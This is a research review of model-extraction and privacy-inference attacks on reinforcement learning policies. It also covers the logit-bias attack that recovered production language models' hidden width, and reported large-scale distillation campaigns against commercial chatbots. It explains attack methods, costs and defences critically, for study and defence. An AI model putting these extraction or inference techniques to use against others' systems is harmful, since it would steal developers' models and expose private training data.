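In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied CartPole policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO before Chen and colleagues published what they describe as the first extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning. Behzadan and Hsu wanted to find adversarial inputs, small changes to what a policy observes that make it choose a different action. The attacker calculates changes that alter the copy's actions and hopes they also alter the target's.

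Behzadan and Hsu's attacker can see the target's rewards as well as its states and actions, and has a replica of the environment. It records 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps, the equivalent of two, five or ten full episodes. The copying method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, trains a network to estimate action values. One part of its loss pushes the network to prefer the action a_T that the target took:

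max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T),

where m(a) is 0 for the target's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the target pushed left, and the copy values left at 5.0 and right at 4.5. The copy already prefers left, but the loss is still 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero only when left is ahead by 0.8. Other parts of the loss make the values consistent with the recorded rewards. The copy then continues to learn from its own practice.

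The same method worked on all three kinds of target without any attempt to identify the algorithm. After 100,000 training steps, the copies were not yet optimal CartPole policies but were already useful for attacks. This weakens the case that an attacker needs to know the algorithm, at least for this purpose.

In one attack, a second agent learned when to interfere with the target's observations, using the copy's values to decide which action would do the most harm. The target's return fell by 478 to 491 points out of 500, with an average of 6 to 11 interferences per episode. However, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every interference made the target take the action the attacker intended. An attacker with that much control hardly needs a copy, because pushing the cart in the same direction at every step in CartPole topples the pole in about nine steps.

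Their other experiment did not make this assumption. They calculated small changes that altered the copy's action and checked whether the same changes altered the target's. The table shows the average number of successes in an episode of 500 steps.

| Steps recorded | DQN target | A2C target | PPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

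With 5,000 recorded steps, the attack changed the target's action in roughly a third of the states. With 1,000, success depended heavily on the target. The table doesn't include a comparison with a policy that the attacker trained independently in the same environment. Behzadan had already shown that adversarial inputs can transfer between such policies, so it is hard to tell how much the copying contributed.

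On Pong, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial inputs worked more often when generated from an extracted copy of the target than from reference policies trained with other algorithms. The copy both imitated the target and used its algorithm, so it is similarly unclear which of these helped. They credit the shared algorithm, which makes the gradients of the two networks more alike. If they are right, an attacker who knows the algorithm might do nearly as well with an ordinary reference policy trained with it, without imitating the target.

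Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a stand-in by imitation, but they used the target's value for every action, which is more than closed-box access provides. With these values, the attacker may not need a copy at all. The researchers describe a method that nudges each input number up and down and measures the effect on the output. This takes two queries per input number, or eight for CartPole's four-number state. Images require many more queries, so they propose sampling only the most influential pixels.

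### Copying without the environment

Both GAIL and the method of Behzadan and Hsu need an environment in which to train the copy, which is a problem if the developer's simulator is private.

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) describes an attack on a game-playing agent by an attacker who doesn't know its algorithm or hyper-parameters and has no access to the training environment, and so cannot train a similar agent. The attacker instead trains a network to approximate the agent's actions, then uses it to find changes to the current observation that will alter an action several steps later.

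*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang and colleagues, ICML 2024) goes further by assuming an attacker who can query the target but has no environment and does not know the range of the target's inputs. Such an attacker could send a CartPole policy lists of four numbers and receive actions in return, without knowing whether a typical pole angle is 0.1 or 100. Most of the queries could be states that never occur in practice, and a copy trained on them might be useless in the states that do.

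The attacker has to estimate which states the target normally encounters, and trains a reward model to guide the search for them. Zhuang and colleagues found that a target is harder to imitate when the queries resemble its normal inputs, so difficulty in imitating it can be a sign that the attacker is searching among the right states.

A simple controller shows why this might happen. Suppose a policy pushes with a force proportional to the pole's tilt, up to some maximum. At large tilts it always pushes with full force in one direction or the other, which a copy can learn from a few examples. Near upright, the force varies with every small change in angle, so the copy has much more to learn.

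According to the abstract of *Stealthy Imitation*, the attack consistently outperformed earlier data-free methods adapted to policies, across a range of control tasks with many inputs. This is a considerable advance on CartPole and Pong. The attack does not help much with hyper-parameter inference, though, because an attacker without an environment can copy the policy but cannot train reference policies without first building a substitute simulator.

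Zhuang continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (2025), on the risks of model stealing and possible countermeasures.

### Robots, vehicles and newer policies

In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry warn that an attacker with a copy of a physical system's controller can predict what the system will do next and plan around it. They study neural network controllers for systems with random disturbances, where the same action does not always lead to the same next state.

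Research on this kind of theft is still sparse. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, says that extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning "remain limited" and discusses the work of Behzadan, Chen and Zhuang. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites just two works for reinforcement learning in its list of systems that attackers have copied. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures are six years old and cover five standard algorithms on two simple games.

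*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists model extraction among the threats to these vehicles, by routes that include repeated queries, reverse engineering, unauthorised access to files and measurements of the hardware. Several of these routes go well beyond closed-box access. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) includes experimental work from 2022 in its review of model stealing, in which Zhang, Shen and colleagues developed an extraction attack on the localisation system of autonomous vehicles. That system estimates where the vehicle is but does not decide how to drive.

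Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. No published experiment appears to have copied one of these by observing or querying it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that research on attacking them has concentrated on making robots misbehave and has largely overlooked privacy. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) catalogues attacks including hidden backdoors, misleading signs and textures, and ways around safety restrictions.

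These attackers may need a copy less than Behzadan and Hsu's did. *VLA-Hijack* (2026), for example, presents an adversarial patch meant to transfer between vision-language-action models. If a patch designed on one model also works on others, the attacker can design it on a public model instead of a copy of the target.

Copying a large robot policy could also be difficult and expensive. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues that developers train such policies on large, varied, private datasets, sometimes from several kinds of robot. An attacker who watches one or a few robots sees only a small part of what the policy can do. Querying it through an online service could run into rate limits or high fees, and an imperfect copy would be worth less than the original. The argument is plausible, but it is made in defence of a watermark that copying might remove. It also applies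 mainly to theft of the whole policy. An attacker who wants only a robot's behaviour on one repetitive warehouse task might need far fewer recordings.

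## Experiments that recover the environment or the data

The environment, like an objective setting, changes which policy is best. If a wall blocks the shortest route through the building where a robot trains, the robot should learn to take a detour, whatever its learning rate or training time. An attacker who knows the reward should therefore find the environment easier to infer than an optimisation setting.

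### Searching for a floor plan

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues trained a DQN agent to cross a grid while avoiding obstacles, using an aerial view of the grid. When they removed every obstacle inside the grid, the agent still followed its old path. It had memorised the map, so its path showed where the obstacles had been.

Pan and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an attacker could recover floor plans from the policies trained on them. They generated 20 plans of 7 by 7 cells, each cell either free or part of a wall. A simulated robot senses the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and at each step it moves one cell or stays still. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for staying still or hitting something, and otherwise gets 0.

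To study a worst case, Pan and colleagues assume in this experiment that the attacker can query the policy in any state and knows the reward function, the discount factor, the possible states and actions, and where episodes start. The attacker also knows some rules about the layout: the outer walls are in place, the free cells are all connected, there is exactly one goal, and walls are one cell thick.

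There are 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, ways to fill the grid before applying the rules, so the attacker cannot try them all. Pan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of guesses by a process modelled on natural selection:

1. **Start with random plans.** Each plan is a list of 49 ones and zeros that obeys the building rules.
2. **Score each plan.** The attacker finds the best policy for the plan by training one on it, then counts the states in which this policy agrees with the target. For a plan T, the score is Σ Δ(π_target(s), π_T(s)), where the sum runs over the states s, and Δ is 1 if the two policies agree and 0 if they don't.
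3. **Keep the best.** The highest-scoring plans go into the next generation unchanged.
4. **Breed the rest.** To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two plans at random and takes the one with the higher score. A child gets a middle stretch of its list from one parent and the two ends from the other.
5. **Mutate.** Each cell of a child flips between wall and free with a probability of 5%, which changes 2.45 cells on average. The algorithm discards children that break the rules, and returns to step 2 once the new generation is full.

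Such a search can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan fits better. Pan and colleagues therefore ran it eight times with different seeds and kept the plan with the highest score. They compared this method with random search, which generates plans and keeps the best, and with a second DQN trained to flip one cell at a time, with the score as its reward. The table shows the percentage of cells each method got right.

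| Search method | DQN target | Policy-gradient target |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.31 | 68.55 |
| Search by a second DQN | 81.63 | 71.42 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55 | 95.83 |

On average, the genetic algorithm got about five of the 49 cells wrong for a DQN target and two for a policy-gradient target, which was trained with a simpler relative of PPO. It took 4,511 seconds for the DQN target and 4,063 for the policy-gradient target, while the other methods had 5,000 seconds.

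These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most cells in a floor plan are free. If walls fill a quarter of the cells, a random plan with the same share of walls is right in 62.5% of cells, and an empty plan is right in 75%. The attack on DQN gets about 5 cells wrong, compared with about 12 for the empty plan. Even one wrong cell can matter a lot, since it can block a doorway.

Pan and colleagues also leave it slightly unclear how they chose the runs reported in the table. They say they kept the run with the highest score, which an attacker can do, but they also describe the figures as "the best recovery rate", which could mean they picked the run with the most correct cells. An attacker could not do that without already having the floor plan.

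Pan and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because several environments can explain the same policy. In an open room with the goal on the left, the best move from most cells is left whether or not there is a pillar near the right-hand wall. The building rules eliminate only some of these environments. Richens and colleagues' procedure reduces this kind of ambiguity by giving an agent many goals, but this robot has only one.

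The search also needs a policy for every plan it considers. That is feasible for a world of 49 cells but would be a serious obstacle with a realistic simulator, where training a single policy can take hours.

### Why action probabilities reveal more

A DQN agent outputs one of five moves in each state, which carries at most 2.3 bits of information, and many wrong floor plans lead to the same move. Pan and colleagues' progress curves for one floor plan show this effect. The candidate plans in the DQN runs matched the agent's moves better, on average, than those in the policy-gradient runs matched that agent's probabilities, but only about 70% of their cells were correct. In some of the policy-gradient runs, more than 90% of cells were correct.

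A policy-gradient agent returns a probability for each of the five moves. In the attack, two sets of probabilities match only if the distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences, is below 0.02. If the target goes left 70% of the time and up 30%, a candidate policy with 71% and 29% matches, but one with 72% and 28% does not. A wrong plan is much less likely to pass this test by chance.

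Probabilities can also show whether the agent ever trained in a state. Training usually pushes the probability of a good move close to 1 in familiar states, but the probabilities may still be spread over several moves in a state that never came up. A DQN agent returns a single move in both cases. Here, a state is a set of eight distances, and each floor plan allows only certain sets. If the agent's probabilities are spread out for some set of distances, the true plan may have no cell where the robot would measure them.

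This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two kinds of target also learned with different algorithms. A cleaner test would attack the same policy-gradient agents twice, once using their action probabilities and once using only their most likely actions. Oh and colleagues varied the output in this way for image classifiers and found full outputs far more informative than labels alone.

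The search by a second DQN even gave the opposite result, recovering more cells from DQN targets than from policy-gradient ones. The strict threshold may be one reason, because if nearly every wrong plan gets a low score, the scores give little indication of which flips are improvements. Probabilities contain more information, but an attacker still needs a search method that can use it.

### Identifying the training environment from returns

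In Pan and colleagues' second experiment, the attacker has a list of candidate environments and wants to know which one the developer used. For example, a competitor might want to know which version of a manufacturer's robot a policy was made for.

The attack classifier learns from how reference policies trained in each candidate environment perform in all of them. Its input is the mean and variance of a policy's return over several runs in each environment, so six candidates give 12 numbers per policy. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates groups with flat boundaries. The attacker then runs the target policy in the same environments and gives the classifier the resulting 12 numbers.

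| Task | What differs between candidates | Algorithm | Candidates | Chance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | PPO | 6 | 16.7 | 81.3 |
| Half Cheetah, a running robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | PPO | 6 | 16.7 | 82.3 |
| Bipedal Walker | Angular speed of the body | PPO | 9 | 11.1 | 88.9 |
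| TORCS, a car racing simulator | Friction of road and surroundings | DQN | 5 | 20.0 | 94.3 |

The accuracy figures come from unseen training runs, unlike Chen, Guo and colleagues' main result on identifying algorithms. Pan and colleagues trained policies with 32 seeds in each environment, then used the policies from eight of those seeds to train the classifier and the rest to test it. For Hopper, the test covered 144 policies, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. Eight reference policies per candidate and a very simple classifier were enough to reach this accuracy, so the environment must leave a fairly strong trace in the returns.

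An attacker who skips the classifier and picks the environment in which the target performs best will not always find the one it was trained in. In TORCS, a policy trained on a normal road did equally well on normal, rough and very rough roads. The classifier can also use the policy's returns on the slippery roads, and how much those returns vary, to narrow down where it was trained.

The attacker needs a working simulator of every candidate environment, the reward function to calculate returns, and permission or a way to run the target in each environment. The policies for each task also shared an algorithm, network design and training length. In practice, an unfamiliar learning rate could lower a policy's return on some roads, as a different training surface would. The attacker would then need reference policies that vary in both learning rate and training surface.

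Attacks of this kind tend to work best on policies that have overfitted, that is, policies that rely on peculiarities of their training environment. Chen, Qu and Zheng (2025), in *Membership inference attack based on imitation learning for deep reinforcement learning*, target policies that generalise well. They train a copy to predict the target's actions from recorded trajectories, observe how the copy behaves in several environments, and combine several classifiers to infer private information about the target's training. According to the abstract, this method outperformed both a single neural network and a support vector machine that used the mean and variance of returns, the features used in Pan and colleagues' attack. The abstract gives no accuracy figures.

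The attacker can run a copy in any environment without querying the target again. But a new environment is likely to produce states that the recordings do not cover, so some of the behaviour given to the classifiers could come from the copying instead of from the target's training.

An attacker may also want to know what the agent senses. In *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models*, Zhou, Mo and colleagues (2023) analysed trajectories to infer either the values that a policy observed or which variables it observed. For example, someone who saw only the pushes of a CartPole policy might try to infer the pole's angle, or whether the policy could sense the cart's position. In the abstract, they claimed a high success rate for both attacks but gave no numbers. The first attack is of little use to a closed-box attacker who already sees the full state,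 but it could matter when the states are secret, as they might be for a medical device whose actions are visible but whose sensor readings are not.

### Was a trajectory in the training data?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset recorded earlier, such as logs of human drivers. Pan and colleagues considered membership inference inapplicable to reinforcement learning because agents usually generate their own data during training, but that reason doesn't hold for offline learning. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) attacked policies trained offline.

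Their target algorithm was BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). It learns action values from the dataset, as DQN does from its replay memory, but it considers only actions similar to those in the data, to avoid actions whose values it has no evidence for. This restriction also keeps the policy close to its training data, which probably makes the attack easier.

The attacker trains reference policies on datasets of their own and lets each one act in the environment. They then pair the trajectories the policy produces with recorded trajectories that began in the same initial state. A pair is positive if the recorded trajectory was part of that policy's training data and negative otherwise. The attacker discards the states and rewards and keeps only the two sequences of actions, repeating the last action where a sequence is too short. Each action in Hopper has three numbers, so each pair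 is a table with six rows and one column per time step. The attacker trains a neural network to tell positive pairs from negative ones, then applies it to pairs made from the target's behaviour and the trajectories in question.

Gomrokchi and colleagues tested their attack on single trajectories and on batches of 50, where each batch was either entirely in the training data or entirely outside it. The batch attack is relevant when one person contributed many trajectories. For instance, a user might want to know whether a company trained a chatbot on their conversations. The table shows the highest accuracy for each task. Guessing would be right about half the time.

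| Task | Maximum steps per trajectory | Single trajectory (%) | Batch of 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 500 | 84 | 97 |
| Half Cheetah | 200 | 81 | 96 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 200 | 79 | 98 |

The abstract claims accuracy "exceeding 84%" for single trajectories and 97% for batches in all three tasks. In the detailed results, no task exceeds 84% for single trajectories, and Half Cheetah falls just short of 97% for batches. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs, which was ±11 percentage points for single Hopper trajectories.

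Accuracy rose with the length of the trajectories. With only 10 steps, the attack on single trajectories was right 67% of the time for Hopper and 55% for Half Cheetah. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that longer episodes produce better policies, whose behaviour is more predictably related to their training data. But longer trajectories also give the classifier more actions as input, and the experiment changed the episode length and the amount of input together.

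The order of the actions mattered too. Accuracy dropped considerably when Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the attack classifier on recorded trajectories with shuffled steps. BCQ learns from individual steps drawn in random order, so the policy evidently reproduces patterns over time even though it was never trained on whole sequences.

An attacker looking for a few training trajectories among many others would get lower precision than the table reports. For single Hopper trajectories, the reported precision and recall imply that the classifier flags 75% of training trajectories and about 6.5% of others. Among 1,000 trajectories, of which 10 were in the training data, it would flag seven or eight correctly and about 64 wrongly.

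Gomrokchi and colleagues collected data by training agents with another algorithm, and two such agents can behave quite differently. If a target's training trajectories came from one agent and the other trajectories from a different one, the classifier could succeed by identifying which agent had recorded a trajectory, even if the policy held no trace of that particular trajectory. This would also help explain why batches were so much easier to classify, as 50 trajectories from the same agent show its behaviour more clearly than one.

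### Auditing a policy for unauthorised data

A later experiment gives some support to that explanation. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a version of Gomrokchi and colleagues' attack on data from a single source. They split each dataset into two random halves, trained policies on each half, and used the attack to infer which half a policy had learned from. The attack's accuracy was between 45% and 48%, no better than guessing.

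This result is inconclusive because accuracy was only about 50% even on the classifier's own training examples. The classifier had failed to learn anything, and a different design might have done better. Du and colleagues suggest that two halves of one dataset are so similar that policies trained on them behave indistinguishably. If so, an attacker can identify the source of a policy's data more easily than whether the data included a particular recording.

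ORL-Auditor lets the owner of an offline reinforcement learning dataset test whether a suspect policy was trained on it. Google and DeepMind publish such datasets under licences with conditions on their use, and a company may suspect that a former employee took data to a competitor. The owner has no access to the environment, but can submit states from the dataset to the suspect policy and see its actions.

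ORL-Auditor uses the owner's dataset to train 15 reference policies with different seeds and a critic, a network that estimates the return to expect after a given action in a given state. It then queries each reference policy and the suspect policy for an action in every state of a recorded trajectory, and uses the critic to estimate the value of each action. For a trajectory with 500 states, this produces a series of 500 values for each policy. ORL-Auditor averages the 15 reference series and measures how far each policy's series is from that average.

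A statistical procedure called Grubbs' test then decides whether the suspect is an outlier. It calculates

G = |d − μ| / σ,

where d is the suspect's distance from the average series, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. With 15 values and a significance level of 0.01, the threshold for G is about 2.7. If μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.01, a suspect at a distance of 0.06 has a G of 1 and fits in with the reference policies. A suspect at 0.09 has a G of 4, and the auditor concludes that it did not learn from this trajectory.

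Du and colleagues tested the tool on three tasks and four training algorithms, with five datasets per task, each recorded by a different agent. For every combination, the auditor checked 15 policies trained on the owner's dataset and 120 trained on the other four. Using the sum of absolute differences as the distance, the auditor correctly identified 95% to 99.5% of the policies trained on the owner's dataset. It cleared more than 99% of the others in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but wrongly flagged about 5% when the TD3PlusBC algorithm was used on Bipedal Walker. Most of those policies had learned the task poorly, so their behaviour reflected the data less clearly.

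They also audited policies trained on four public Half Cheetah datasets. The auditor flagged at least 95% of the policies trained on the audited dataset and none of the others. But these datasets were easy to tell apart. Policies that imitated the dataset recorded from an expert had an average return of about 12,600, while those that imitated the dataset of random actions averaged about 0.

ORL-Auditor gives a separate verdict on each trajectory, but the main experiments do not show that it can identify which trajectories a developer used, because each suspect policy was trained on either the owner's whole dataset or a different one. A harder test would audit a policy trained on half of the owner's trajectories and check whether the verdicts identified that half.

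The test assumes that the suspect used the data and looks for evidence against this. The significance level therefore limits how often the auditor wrongly clears a policy that used the data, but not how often it accuses an innocent developer. Du and colleagues say that a level of 0.01 means 99% confidence in the auditor's judgments, but the level doesn't give an owner that confidence in an accusation. A stricter level makes wrongful accusations more likely, because a suspect has to differ more before the auditor clears it. In Du and colleagues' experiments on Bipedal Walker, the auditor cleared fewer of the innocent TD3PlusBC policies at the stricter levels of 0.001 and 0.0001.

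In these experiments, the reference policies and the suspects were trained with the same algorithm and the default settings of the same software. A developer who trained on the owner's data with unusual settings might produce a policy different enough to count as an outlier. An auditor who could first infer the suspect's settings, as HyperInfer aims to do, could train reference policies to match. No published audit appears to have done this.

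### Reconstructing data from gradients

Attackers can recover much more detail when they can observe the learning process. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, reconstructed individual training steps, including the state, action, reward and next state. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, keep their data private and send only gradients to a central server, which uses them to train a shared network. The attacker intercepts a participant's gradients and also has the shared network and a data sample equal to 0.3% of the training set. This is far more than closed-box access, so the results do not apply to someone who can only watch or query a deployed policy.

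The attack starts with a random guess at a training step, calculates the gradient that this step would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the intercepted one. For a network that estimates action values, the gradient from one step is

(Q(s, a) − y) × ∇Q(s, a), with y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state s′ and is computed with a second, slowly updated copy of the network. Since the reward and the next state affect the gradient only through y, steps that differ in both can have identical gradients. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state with value 10 gives y = 10, and so does a reward of 1.9 followed by a state with value 9.

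He and Anle steered the search towards realistic answers by penalising states far from the average known state, rewards outside the permitted range, and next states that differed from the predictions of a model of the environment's dynamics. To test whether the penalties reduced the ambiguity, they ran the search from ten random starting points for each gradient. In the Atari game Breakout, the average distance between the resulting states fell from 0.284 without the penalties to 0.108 with them. For the Ant robot, it fell only from 0.134 to 0.108.

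The same equation might also be used to find the discount factor, γ. An attacker who knew the training step and both networks could calculate y from the gradient and solve for γ. In the example, where y is 10, the reward is 1 and the next state is worth 10, γ would be 0.9. This would resemble Wang and Gong's calculation of λ.

Reconstruction works best when the gradient comes from a single training step. For Hopper, the average squared error in the state was about 0.000001 for one step and 0.0003 for a batch of ten, which is still small. For the Atari game Pong, where states are images, batches of more than three steps often produced unusable noise. Ordinary training uses larger batches, such as 32 in Mnih and colleagues' DQN or 256 in the CartPole file.

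Participants can also add random noise to their gradients before sending them, but He and Anle found that enough noise to protect the data also made the policy much worse. On Hopper, raising the noise variance from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the share of correctly recovered actions from 81% to 10%. The policy's return fell from 95.5 to 35.

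## Evidence from deployed systems

### Attacks on working controllers

Researchers trained most of the policies attacked so far specifically for those experiments. An attacker outside the laboratory would target a working robot, vehicle, traffic-signal system or trading algorithm, and its owner might never find out.

An attacker can film a warehouse robot from across the room, then train a copy, or the reference policies and attack classifier, on their own computers, where the owner can't see the activity. Querying a policy through an online service leaves records, but the owner still has to distinguish the attacker's queries from normal ones.

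The results of an attack are also hard to recognise. A competitor who infers a discount factor of 0.99 has found a value that many developers use by default. A copied controller will act like the original in ordinary conditions, but so will many that other companies developed independently.

The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks. If owners noticed and publicised 1% of thefts, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 60% after 50 thefts and less than 1% after 500. A complete lack of reports would be evidence against very widespread theft, but almost no evidence against occasional theft. Even the evidence against widespread theft depends on the assumed 1%, because nobody has measured the real rate.

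Much better records exist for commercial language models because customers' queries pass through the provider's servers. These models are also policies, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Agents built on them can take other actions, such as running code.

### Calculating the width of a language model

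Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden dimension of five models that OpenAI offered to customers at the time. This architecture setting, also called the width, is the number of values the network passes to its output layer.

The output layer multiplies these h hidden values by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, far more than h, so the scores cannot all vary independently. In a model with two hidden values and five tokens, for example, every response is a weighted sum of the same two lists of five scores. Once an attacker has two different responses, every later one is a weighted sum of those two, which shows that the width is 2.

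For a real model, the attacker collects the scores for many random prompts and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors distort this count, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped growing after about 2,048 prompts. The average estimate was within 1 of the official width for five of the six public models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

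OpenAI's service did not return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. That was enough. To compare token i with the most likely token R, the attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five. If y is a returned log-probability and z an original score, then

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

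For example, if B is 100 and R's log-probability comes back 97 lower than i's, R's original score was 3 higher.

Each query can compare four tokens with R, and the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width. A width of 2,048 therefore takes roughly 2,049 × 2,049 / 4 queries, or about a million. The table shows the costs of the attack and of recovering the matrix W.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
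|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, so the result is unusually well verified for an attack on a commercial system. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two widths.

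The method only partly recovers W. Many different matrices fit the responses equally well, because earlier layers could compensate for a change in W. For ada, about a million numbers remain undetermined. An unknown reward causes the same kind of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

Like Wang and Gong in their test on Amazon Machine Learning, Carlini and colleagues calculated the setting without training any reference models. But their method needs a model with more outputs than hidden values. A CartPole policy with 64 hidden units has only two outputs, so at most two of its responses can be linearly independent, and the same would be true with 16 units or 1,000. A language model's width also doesn't reveal its learning rate or batch size. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from stealing this layer, though width often correlates with a model's total size.

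Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack privately before publication, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Among other measures, they had suggested refusing queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Attacks that use only the bias still work, but cost about 10 times as much. A provider can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with noise.

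The weakness was not especially hard to find, since Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time.

### Copying through commercial services

Carlini and colleagues end by asking whether stealing part of a model is a greater threat than distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is imitation learning applied to language models, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own products. American companies now accuse competitors of distilling their models on a very large scale without permission.

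OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in early 2025, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had progressed from collecting a model's written reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that also generate and clean training data.

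Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but it did not name a culprit. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the extraction attempts Google blocked during 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world.

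Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic claims for each company.

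| Company accused | February report | September report | Period covered in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
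| MiniMax | 13 million | no total | none given |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total | none given |

The totals should not be read as a ranking because the periods differ too much. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but if it covers all 92 days, it averages 1.6 million exchanges a day, about twice DeepSeek's 860,000.

An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but doesn't say how many Moonshot used. Anthropic counted 3 million exchanges by Zhipu over ten days, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

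### How strong the evidence is

All these figures come from the accusers' own records. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and request metadata. It also says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their services. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders do not have the logs, so they can't verify the number of exchanges or who sent them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

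The logs are better evidence that someone collected Claude's answers than of how much another model gained from them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also reports that distillation substantially improved a model in its own research, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Measuring the gain would require training the same Qwen model with and without the disputed data, which only Alibaba can do.

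The US government has backed the companies' accusations. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. It said their campaigns had been under way since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Official support adds some weight to the accusations, but it is independent confirmation only to the extent that the agencies had evidence beyond what the accusers gave them.

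China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies use worldwide and said American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

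The ministry's charge of a double standard has some force because, as Computer Weekly points out, American developers are also widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. That bears on whether the copying was wrong, but it does not make Anthropic's account of what happened less likely to be true.

### Why a control policy is a different target

If the accusations are broadly right, copying a deployed model by querying it is practical enough for large companies to invest in, though a robot controller may be harder or less rewarding to copy.

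Text can carry much more information than a choice between a few actions. In CartPole, an action carries at most one bit, so a 500-step episode carries at most 500 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries up to 8,300. The real figures are lower because both actions and tokens are partly predictable. A language model will also answer questions on almost any subject, while a CartPole policy shows only how it balances a pole.

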